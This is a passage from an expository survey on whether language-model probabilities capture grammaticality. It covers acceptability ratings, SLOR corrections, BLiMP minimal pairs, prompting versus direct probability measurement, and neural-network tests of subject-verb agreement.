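Averages can look graded even if each person makes a yes-or-no judgment, because people disagree. However, individuals often put the slider somewhere in the middle. They might have done so merely because the slider allowed it. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong and colleagues had found that people rate some even numbers as "more even" than others. Lau and colleagues therefore asked people to place numbers on a slider from odd to even, and pictures of bodies on one from thin to fat. People seldom chose the middle for numbers, while the ratings of sentences were spread out much like those of body weight.

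Ratings of linguists' own examples were also graded. People rated many of the grammatical examples from Adger's 2003 textbook, *Core Syntax*, below some of the ungrammatical ones. Ratings were still graded for the 133 sentences that remained after linguistically trained readers helped remove those with odd meanings.

The language models learned from about 100 million words of plain text, with no information about grammar or acceptability. They included a recurrent neural network, models with hidden classes of words or phrases, and n-gram models, which predict each word from the one, two or three before it. The researchers tried 13 ways of scoring sentences. On translated sentences, the recurrent network did best in every language they tested. The table gives the correlations between its scores and the average human ratings.

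| Test sentences | Raw log probability | SLOR | Best of the 13 scores | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.74–0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66–0.71 |
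| Textbook examples | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73–0.78 |

The last column gives two estimates of how well a single person's ratings match the average of everyone else's. That match is a sensible benchmark but not an upper limit, since one person's ratings are very noisy. On the translated sentences, the corrections brought the network much closer to the benchmark. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.62 for 38%.

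On the textbook examples, n-gram models did best. A model that used only the previous word as context reached 0.51 when the researchers scored each sentence by its worst word, while the network reached 0.04 on the same measure. The network's predictions were also worse with SLOR than with raw log probability. Lau and colleagues point out that these examples are short and usually go wrong at a single place, which a simple model can detect. They infer that linguists' examples are too easy a test, and perhaps unrepresentative of the language speakers learn from.

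However, part of the network's lead on translated sentences may come from detecting faults that are not syntactic. The textbook examples isolate syntax, whereas machine translation also chooses wrong words and garbles meanings. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) supports this interpretation, concluding that a good model of acceptability needs only word frequency, misspellings and the smoothed frequencies of four- or five-word sequences.

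### What the correction gains and loses

Sprouse and colleagues objected that a correlation with graded ratings can measure how well a probabilistic model performs but cannot compare it with a categorical grammar, which does not predict degrees of acceptability. They tested SLOR from trigram models and a recurrent network in three ways, each based on a different assumption about what a theory of grammar should explain.

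Lau and colleagues used the gradient metric, the correlation between SLOR and acceptability ratings. Using this metric presupposes that the theory should explain every difference in acceptability, including differences among grammatical sentences.

For the categorical metric, the researchers divided the SLOR scores into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at the cutoff that best fitted the ratings, then compared the result with linguists' labels. This presupposes that grammaticality is the main influence on acceptability, so that cases like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" are rare.

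The experimental-logic metric tests whether the grammatical sentence in a matched comparison gets the higher score. It assumes that the two sentences differ only in the grammatical property of interest, so that other influences on the score cancel out. On this view, a theory of grammar has to predict the contrast, but other theories can account for the exact ratings.

The test sentences came from 150 contrasts in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, from Adger's textbook and from all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words. The researchers used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to turn people's choices between pairs of orders into a rating for each order.

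| | Journal | Textbook | 120 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings explained by SLOR | 13–15% | 27–31% | 10–20% |
| Variation explained by SLOR with a cutoff | 14–18% | 26–29% | not tested |
| Variation explained by linguists' labels | 61% | 75% | not tested |
| Contrasts that SLOR predicts wrongly | 23–24% | 12–15% | 12–35% |

Sprouse and colleagues count it as a gain that SLOR explains 13 to 31% of the graded variation in the journal and textbook sentences. They weigh this against losses of 43 to 49 percentage points on the categorical metric and 12 to 35% of the contrasts on the experimental-logic metric. The network's failures included contrasts in agreement, ellipsis and long-distance questions. On the gradient metric, the network did slightly better than the n-gram models on the textbook sentences, unlike in the earlier study. The researchers averaged eight examples of each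 sentence type, which reduces noise.

The comparison favors categorical grammar more than it appears to. Linguists assigned the labels according to their own judgments, so the figure of 61% largely measures how far linguists and other speakers agree. Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has combined the journal's many analyses into one grammar that generates the labels, though Adger's textbook does present a single consistent theory. The experimental-logic metric used only journal and textbook contrasts that earlier ratings had confirmed, so the labels could not fail on it. The researchers also tested only SLOR, to avoid choosing among 13 scores after seeing the results, which excluded the worst-word score that had done best on textbook examples. Their figures are good evidence of how much SLOR misses, but weaker evidence of how much any existing grammar explains.

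In their reply, *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau maintain that judgments are intrinsically gradient and that probabilistic models predict them encouragingly well. Neither claim defines grammaticality, and SLOR would not define it either. In Sprouse and colleagues' plots, every order of Chomsky's five words has a negative SLOR, including "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", because the words are less likely in these contexts than in English generally. Most of the journal and textbook sentences score above zero, and the ungrammatical ones are spread widely across the range. Any cutoff low enough to admit Chomsky's sentence would therefore also admit most of the ungrammatical sentences.

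### Whether graded ratings require a graded grammar

A categorical grammar can produce graded ratings if other things also affect them. Suppose that *G(s)* is 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one, and that *c(s)* is the total cost of memory load, implausibility, rare constructions and so on:

$$\text{acceptability}(s) = a\,G(s) - c(s)$$

Acceptability can then take any value, although *G* has only two. If *a* is 3, a grammatical sentence with a penalty of 4 scores −1, and an ungrammatical one with a penalty of 0.5 scores −0.5. This would explain why people rated some of Adger's grammatical examples below some of his ungrammatical ones. The experiment with odd and even numbers does not rule out this explanation, because deciding whether 7 is odd involves almost none of these penalties.

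Lau and colleagues agree that graded acceptability does not establish graded grammaticality. But they object that unless performance effects can be measured independently, defenders of a categorical grammar can attribute every awkward rating to them, which makes the grammar untestable. This is a serious objection, but researchers have identified some of these effects. *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) attributes differences in the acceptability of questions like "What did Mary whine that John bought?" to how common their words and constructions are.

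*How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020), a later paper by members of the same group, provides more direct evidence. People rated sentences after reading a passage of text. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the passage raised the ratings of bad sentences and lowered those of good ones, even when it was unrelated to the sentence. The researchers attribute this to the attention used up by reading the passage, which pushes ratings towards the middle of the scale. An irrelevant passage does not change the rules of English, so some of the gradation must come from performance.

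Sprouse looked for a categorical distinction behind ratings on an open-ended scale. In magnitude estimation, people see a reference sentence with an acceptability of, say, 100, and give 200 to a sentence that seems twice as acceptable. If they do measure this way, changing the reference should multiply all the ratings by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. In 2007 he tested eight kinds of ungrammatical question on two groups, of 22 and 31 students. The first group's reference was "What do you wonder if Larry bought?" These students rated questions like "What did Sarah claim she wrote the article and?" near the middle of the eight kinds, with two kinds clearly better. The second group's reference was a question of that middling kind, and they rated grammatical sentences above it but none of the other ungrammatical kinds.

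The second group seem to have treated the reference as the upper limit for bad sentences, although nobody had told them to divide sentences into good and bad. Sprouse takes this, and his finding that repeated exposure did not raise the ratings of island violations, as support for categorical grammar. The first result shows that people distinguish good sentences from bad ones even when they rate them on a continuous scale. It is weaker evidence that the grammar itself is categorical, because people might also impose a boundary on a continuous property.

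Even if grammaticality has degrees, they need not be probabilities. Lau and colleagues mention a grammar that counts the constraints a structure violates, so a perfect sentence scores zero. Chomsky suggested in 1986 that some questions get worse with each structural barrier the question word crosses. Both proposals define degrees of grammaticality in purely syntactic terms. Lappin now leaves open whether grammaticality is binary or graded.

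### Learned corrections and newer models

SLOR assumes that every language model needs the same correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced this assumption with two adjustable numbers, β for word frequency and γ for length:

$$\text{acceptability}(s) \propto \frac{\log P_m(s) - \beta \log P_u(s) + \gamma}{|s|}$$

SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. The researchers used 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and two families of transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They estimated β and γ from some of the human ratings and tested the formula on the rest. Its correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. In the best cases, this closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the human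 group.

The fitted values show that SLOR corrects too much for rare words. β was below 1 for every model, and generally smaller for larger models, which predict rare words better from context and so need less correction. γ was always positive, which raises the scores of short sentences most, so dividing by length alone had favoured long ones too much. Most of the improvement came from γ.

This supports the case of Lau and colleagues by suggesting that the formula was partly responsible for their low correlations. Two constants are also too few to encode much syntax. But the correction now depends on human ratings and differs from one model to the next. This doesn't matter for predicting acceptability, though a definition of grammaticality could hardly contain constants that change with the size of a model.

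Correlations have continued to rise, though on different test sentences. Lappin reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 for two models from the 2020 study that predict words from the context on both sides. A 2026 study by Jang and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 between human ratings and the models' length-corrected or similarly normalised probabilities. When the researchers instead asked models to rate the sentences, the highest correlation was 0.89. These ratings are not sentence probabilities, because they can reflect anything the model has learned, including what people have written about grammar. They show that current models predict acceptability well, but not that acceptability is a form of corrected probability.

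Graded predictions can also be accurate within a single type of construction. When a question moves the question word out of one of two verb phrases joined by "and", speakers find some examples more acceptable than others. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) found correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between speakers' ratings and how strongly language models link the question word to the gap it leaves. A simple ban on such movement would not predict these differences, but a categorical rule combined with differences in meaning or processing might.

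Psycholinguists also use SLOR without treating it as a theory of grammar. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), which studies sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", uses SLOR to control for predictability, word frequency and length.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tests SLOR on generic sentences, which make general statements such as "Tigers have stripes". The sentences are all grammatical, and people's ratings of them depend on factors such as how common the property is. SLOR had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with the ratings, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 for the models' direct answers. SLOR can therefore predict some differences in acceptability among grammatical sentences.

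## What minimal pairs show about a language model's grammar

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical, which all speakers have, is "entirely foreign" to language models, because their judgments rest on likelihood alone. He gave ChatGPT the start of a sentence about a little duck that had met some horses, and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", which is much more common but does not agree with "duck".

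The duck example is weak evidence, since people also let a verb agree with a nearer noun, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and nobody infers that they lack the rule. But Katzir's general point doesn't depend on that example. Training adjusts a language model to predict text, and neither its raw probabilities nor the corrected ones sort sentences as a speaker's rules do. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) responds to Katzir by examining a separate question, whether a model also represents grammaticality in its internal activations. Minimal pairs test only whether grammaticality affects a model's probabilities when everything else is equal.

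### Scoring one sentence against another

In the standard test, researchers compute the probability a model assigns to each sentence in a minimal pair, and the model passes if the grammatical one is more probable. Guessing would be right half the time. The two sentences have nearly the same words and length, so researchers don't need a probability cutoff or a linking function.

The best-known collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast in English, grouped under 12 phenomena, and used a program to fill each template with words to make 1,000 pairs. They then asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in five pairs of each kind. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals 88.6% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct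 choices for some of the phenomena. The simplest model used only the previous four words.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Four-word context | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
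| What a verb can combine with | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| All 67 kinds | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 scored close to individual people on agreement but was much further behind them on islands and quantifiers. The quantifier contrasts depend at least partly on meaning, so the overall score does not measure syntax alone.

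Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, object that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar. That argument works for pairs that contrast "disgust" with "disgusts", but less well for those that contrast "disturbing" with "boasting", which are different verbs with different meanings and frequencies.

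Later collections cover many more languages, sometimes without any human checking. A language model can do the checking instead, but this makes the benchmarks easier for language models (*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, 2026).

Evelina Leivada and her colleagues object to testing models with minimal pairs. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already shows "an inherent discrepancy from humans". In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued that researchers who use pairs for models and single sentences for people are applying different standards. They reasoned that if probability reveals what a model knows about grammar, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they found classified only 60% of sentences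 correctly for one version of GPT-3.5 and 58% for another. A further search across 13 models and two sets of sentences, including BLiMP, produced accuracies of 55 to 61%.

### How messages and errors produce a string

Hu and colleagues answered this objection in the paper that demonstrated how badly probability separates unpaired sentences. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. Their starting point is how text comes about. A writer has some message *m* to express, and either puts it into words according to the rules of the language (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string is the sum over all the ways in which it could have arisen:

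$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\;\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\;P(g \mid m)\;P(m)$$

The last factor is how often people want to express the message, the middle one is how often they express it correctly or incorrectly, and the first is how likely they are to produce this string in that case.

To simplify the sum, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, even though they describe the same event. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free wording of some message.

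They also need a model of errors. Suppose that each error has a small probability ε and that a writer could make any of *K* different errors at each step. The probability that someone who means *m* will produce a particular string *d* errors away from the correct one is then about

$$P(s, g{=}0 \mid m) \approx (1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{\epsilon}{K}\right)^{d}$$

If ε is 0.01 and *K* is 10, each specific error makes a string about 1,000 times less probable. Suppose also that the message of "The moon emerges" has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and that of "The moons emerge" a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. These numbers are invented, but they show how an ungrammatical string can win:

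| String | Most likely origin | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | A common message, worded correctly | 10⁻⁶ |
| The moon emerge | The same common message, with one error | 10⁻⁹ |
| The moons emerge | A rare message, worded correctly | 10⁻¹⁰ |

GPT-2's preference for "The moon emerge" over "The moons emerge" therefore doesn't show that it failed to learn agreement.

Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" gives the right result, because both strings come from the same message. If *s* is the grammatical string and *s′* the version with one error, *P(s)* is about *P(m)* and *P(s′)* is about *P(m)* × ε/*K*. The probability of the message cancels:

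$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx \log \frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

The cancellation requires that *s′* is most likely a failed attempt at *s*. Hu and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a minimal pair, but their example does not meet it. They count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" as a minimal pair because they differ by one change, although the second is more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". Any pair built by changing one word can have the same problem. A wrong choice on such a pair is weak evidence about the model's grammar, and a test that contains many of these pairs will underestimate the model's grammar.

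### Testing the framework

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for the English pairs, and smaller models from the same two families, trained on Chinese, for the Chinese pairs.

If the members of a pair share a message, their probabilities should be correlated across pairs, because a rare message should make both sentences less probable than a common one would. The correlation should weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning. The researchers measured this difference using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The correlation was strong in both languages and generally fell as the difference in meaning grew. But this is a weak test, because two strings with almost the same words would also have correlated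 probabilities in a model that ignored word order.

The second prediction concerns people's acceptability ratings. Hu and colleagues assume that acceptability depends on how plausible the message is and how many errors the string contains. Plausibility cancels within a pair, so the gap between the two ratings should follow the gap between the two log probabilities. It did for pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a textbook of Chinese syntax. This result is more informative, because a model that ignored grammar would not be expected to give larger gaps where people judge the errors to be worse.

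The same reasoning implies that the two gaps should correspond less closely in pairs with less similar meanings. Hu and colleagues found this in English but found no clear evidence of it in Chinese. They suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in semantic distance, that the Chinese embeddings may have been poor, or that Chinese speakers may weigh different things when they judge sentences. The study also had only 213 Chinese pairs, compared with 1,883 English ones, so the lack of clear evidence may be due to noise. Hu and colleagues intend the framework to apply to any language, but this prediction has support only from English.

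The third prediction is that unpaired sentences will overlap. A grammatical sentence *a* with message *m<sub>a</sub>* scores above an unrelated ungrammatical string *b*, one error away from expressing *m<sub>b</sub>*, only if

$$\log P(m_a) - \log P(m_b) > -\log\frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

With the invented numbers above, the ungrammatical string gets the higher probability whenever its message is more than 1,000 times as probable as the grammatical string's. Messages differ in probability by far more than that, so there should be many such cases. The AUC scores, which never exceeded 0.75, fit this prediction. They cover raw probability and four corrections: SLOR, mean log probability, and two that compare the model with a process that picks words at random. Only SLOR and mean log probability, which average over the length of the sentence, did consistently better than the others, although all four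 corrections should help by evening out differences between messages.

The missing cutoff is therefore no evidence for or against models' sensitivity to grammar. Hu and colleagues' framework predicts it even for a model that has learned the agreement rule perfectly, and a model that has learned no grammar would show an overlap too. The evidence for sensitivity is the two models' success on about 80% of the English pairs.

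This also weakens Leivada's objection about double standards. The human counterpart of a string's probability is how often people say the string, and no cutoff on that frequency would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences either. When people judge a single sentence, they are not estimating how often it is said. The objection still has some force against anyone who proposes a language model as a theory of speakers, because such a theory has to explain how people judge single sentences, and string probabilities alone do not explain this.

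### Whether the framework assumes grammaticality

The variable *g* in Hu and colleagues' equation is separate from the message and from the probability of the string. Its value depends on whether the writer followed "the grammatical rules of the language", which the equation does not specify. Both the message and grammaticality affect a string's probability, and either can make it low, so we cannot infer grammaticality from probability alone.

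Hu and colleagues, who think that language models have learned a good deal of grammar, call it "uncontroversial" that string probability is not the same as grammaticality. They thereby concede an important part of irreducibility. The message cannot replace the rules either. Each message includes a choice of wording, so it already contains some of the sentence's form, and the rules must still determine which string expresses it correctly.

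A grammatical string is not always more probable than every string that differs from it by one word. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", so this comparison cannot define grammaticality. Excluding "The moon emerge" as a botched version of a different sentence would require already knowing which sentences are correct. The test with minimal pairs has the same limitation. It checks whether a model's probabilities agree with a label, but a linguist or a template has to supply the label. "I saw a cat" is more probable than "I saw a yak", and the probabilities alone don't show that this pair, unlike the one with "disgust" and "disgusts", contains no error.

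The framework is neutral on the other claims made for autonomy. Its three predictions would be the same even if its rules referred to meaning or discourse, in which case syntax would not be self-contained. The framework also describes how text arises, not how a model works internally. A model could reproduce the effect of *g* on the probabilities without having anything that corresponds to *g*.

### Other things that lower a sentence's probability

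If surprisal rises for many reasons, a rise does not show that a string is ungrammatical. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues 2025) compares this to tasting food, where a grimace may mean too much salt or too much oregano. Studies that use only grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cannot show whether surprisal also rises for reasons other than ungrammaticality. Leivada, Montero and colleagues therefore compared 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", with four altered versions of each.

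| Alteration | New ending | Expected rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent but normal | cold beer | Smallest |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | Low |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops | Medium |
| Ungrammatical | water cold | Largest |

Tears count as only pragmatically odd because one could in principle drink them. The researchers reasoned that if probability is a good indicator of grammaticality, the ungrammatical version should stand out. They tested eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

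In all eight models, the ungrammatical, semantically odd and pragmatically odd endings had much higher surprisal than "cold beer". The semantically odd ending had the highest surprisal in every model. The ungrammatical ending's surprisal was not significantly different from the pragmatically odd ending's in seven models, and was lower in the eighth. Leivada, Montero and colleagues conclude that probability differences alone are not enough to determine what a model has learned about syntax.

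The experiment has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested only one kind of error, an adjective after its noun, and that order is normal in Spanish and other languages the models have learned. The error is also mild for a system that reads from left to right. "Water" is an excellent continuation of "a glass of", and "a glass of water cold" could go on "enough to hurt his teeth", so the string becomes ungrammatical only if it ends there. "Laptops", by contrast, is a bad continuation of "a glass of" as soon as it appears. Other grammatical errors might raise surprisal much more.

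Even if the pattern held for every kind of error, it would not contradict the framework of Hu and colleagues. Replacing "water" with "laptops" turns a common message into one that hardly anybody wants to express, while reversing "cold water" keeps the message and adds an error. The framework does not imply that an error lowers a string's probability more than a change of message does, and in the example of the moons the error lowers it less. The experiment does show that we cannot infer ungrammaticality directly from a rise in surprisal.

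Leivada, Montero and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for success on minimal pairs, that the ungrammatical string matches the forms in the training text less closely. Many BLiMP pairs cannot rule this out. In "Rachelle had bought that chairs", for example, "chairs" follows "that", which is rare, so a model could choose correctly based only on which words tend to appear next to each other. The explanation is less convincing for GPT-2's 99.6% on reflexive pronouns, where the model limited to four words of context scored 47.9%. A proper test needs pairs in which the ungrammatical string contains the more familiar sequence, such as "cabinets are" rather than "cabinets is".

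### Asking models for judgments

Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as they would ask a person. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT this way. They asked each model about 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, ten times each. The models were right 57% of the time. They answered "yes" to 75% of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. About a fifth of the time, a model's answer differed from its previous answer about the same sentence. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were more consistent and far better at recognising the ungrammatical ones.

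Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its grammar. A system trained on text that never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned every rule of English and still be unable to answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with measuring a model's probabilities directly. To test agreement directly, they would give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. To test it by prompting, they would quote the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

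Hu and Levy tested six models on 735 minimal pairs, along with other tasks. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that showed one, at least for models above chance. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measurements. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that the extra demands of prompting affect small models most.

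Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Katzir denies that models have any such division. The comparison is a useful warning against drawing conclusions from one failed prompt, but it fits linguists' notion of competence badly. A string probability depends partly on how often people write about several moons, which is not part of a speaker's knowledge of English agreement.

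Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) responded directly to Dentella and colleagues in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with a partner and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two. The two GPT-3.5 models nearly always assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence on every phenomenon except centre-embedding. People had judged the centre-embedded sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time. Some of these sentences lacked a verb, like the strings that Gibson and Thomas found people accept. The models' probability differences also predicted how many people had accepted each sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 (negative because fewer people accepted the more surprising sentences).

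Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned the labels. Dentella and colleagues had labeled "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. Dentella and colleagues had also labeled "themselves" an error when it refers to one person, but some speakers use it that way. Such disagreement may reflect differences between speakers' grammars rather than lapses of attention.

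Finally, they gave the models the same instructions as the human participants, who had to choose one of two keys. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two GPT-3.5 models that Dentella and colleagues had tested remained near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels better than people did. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of the field, concluded that the earlier negative results "should be strongly qualified".

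Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that the sentences had been online before the newer models were tested, and that a model can outperform people without behaving like them. They also found answers that no person would give, such as a remark about a history lesson instead of a judgment. The failures of 2022 and early 2023 came from particular models with a particular prompt, so they do not show that a system trained to predict text cannot judge grammaticality. But a high score on 80 sentences doesn't show that such a system judges them as people do.

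A newer study by Jang and colleagues supports the first conclusion. Its best prompted ratings matched human ratings more closely than sentence probabilities did. This bears on Katzir's claim that a model can judge only by likelihood, because a model that produces judgments by predicting words need not be judging how likely the sentence is. When a model answers "no" to a question about "The moon emerge", it does so because "no" is a likely word after that question. The probability of that answer is separate from the probability of "The moon emerge", so a model can give a sentence a high probability and still reject it.

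## How neural models behave on tests of syntactic structure

A model based only on which words tend to be neighbours should assign a higher probability to "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than to the version with "is", because "cabinets are" is the more natural sequence. In 1957 Chomsky based a second argument against statistical models on such cases. A verb agrees with its subject however many words come between them, so his pattern "The man who ... are here" is ungrammatical whatever words complete the relative clause. As Adger explains, a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of earlier words cannot capture this, because a speaker can always make the clause longer than that number.

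Enlarging the window of a count-based model soon becomes impractical. To connect "keys" with "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", the model must count five-word sequences, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ of them. Adding one adjective, as in "The keys to the old cabinet are", requires six-word sequences.

Recurrent neural networks have no such window. They summarise everything read so far in a list of numbers, the state *h*, and update it after each word *w* with the same function *f*:

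$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, w_t)$$

If part of the network's state records that the subject is plural, the network can keep that record through a clause of any length. But each subject whose verb has not yet appeared needs its own record, so a network whose state has limited precision will fail when clauses are nested deeply enough.

At each word, a transformer can instead draw directly on any earlier word within a maximum context, which was about 1,000 words or word parts for GPT-2. This is still a fixed window, so Chomsky's argument applies to any clause that exceeds it, but no ordinary sentence is that long. A transformer also applies the same learned operations at different distances rather than storing a count for every sequence. Both kinds of network could therefore learn agreement at any distance that matters in practice. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do so when trained only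 to predict text.

### The first agreement tests

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million examples of present-tense verbs from Wikipedia. They tested whether an LSTM could predict from the words before each verb if the verb would be singular or plural. An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer than simpler recurrent networks.

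When trained specifically to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the network was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But most of the examples were easy, since a network that saw only the common nouns before the verb was wrong just 4.2% of the time. The informative cases contain attractors, nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". The first network's error rate rose to 17.6% with four attractors, and to 25% with a single attractor inside a relative clause without "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

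Linzen and colleagues then trained a network only to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of each verb. It chose the wrong form 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest cases. A Google model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters did little better. It was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, and with four it did worse than always answering "singular". The researchers concluded that word prediction alone did not provide enough information to learn agreement.

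In 2017, Adger took this result as support for Chomsky. He wrote that the network trained only on word prediction had "failed miserably", and that its below-chance score suggested it was relying on the irrelevant nouns. He gave little weight to the other network's better score because its training had singled out the property of the verb that mattered, and children get no such help. He concluded that even LSTMs are "incapable of learning" that a verb agrees with the head of its subject whatever comes between them.

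### Agreement in nonsense sentences

A network can also get agreement right without using syntax. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed this clue by replacing the content words in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian sentences with random words of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the correct choice is "finds", not "find". At least three words always separated the two words that had to agree.

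The LSTMs were trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each language, with no information about grammar. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, full network | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Nonsense, full network | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Nonsense, network limited to five-word windows | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
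| Nonsense, counts of five-word sequences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

The counts were of little use on nonsense sentences, whereas the full network's accuracy fell by only 6 to 14 percentage points. Italian speakers' accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 94.5% to 88.4%. In Hebrew and Russian, the network with a five-word window (third row) did almost as well as the full one, so much of the success there did not require a long memory. Sometimes the first of the two agreeing words was still inside the window, and sometimes a nearer adjective showed the right grammatical number. English gives the clearest evidence of long-distance agreement, but the English test came from only 41 original sentences.

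Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English network on the sentences that Linzen and colleagues had used. It did far better than either of the earlier word-prediction models and almost as well as the network trained explicitly on agreement. They credited careful tuning but did not establish which difference between the models caused the improvement. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Google model was much larger than theirs.

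Adger's claim that such networks cannot learn agreement was therefore overturned after about a year. Later models strengthened the case against it. BERT, a Google transformer from 2018, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested it on verbs, adjectives and determiners in 26 languages and reported 94.3% correct choices, with a small decline over longer distances. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) show that GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the grammatical verb in all but a few of their examples.

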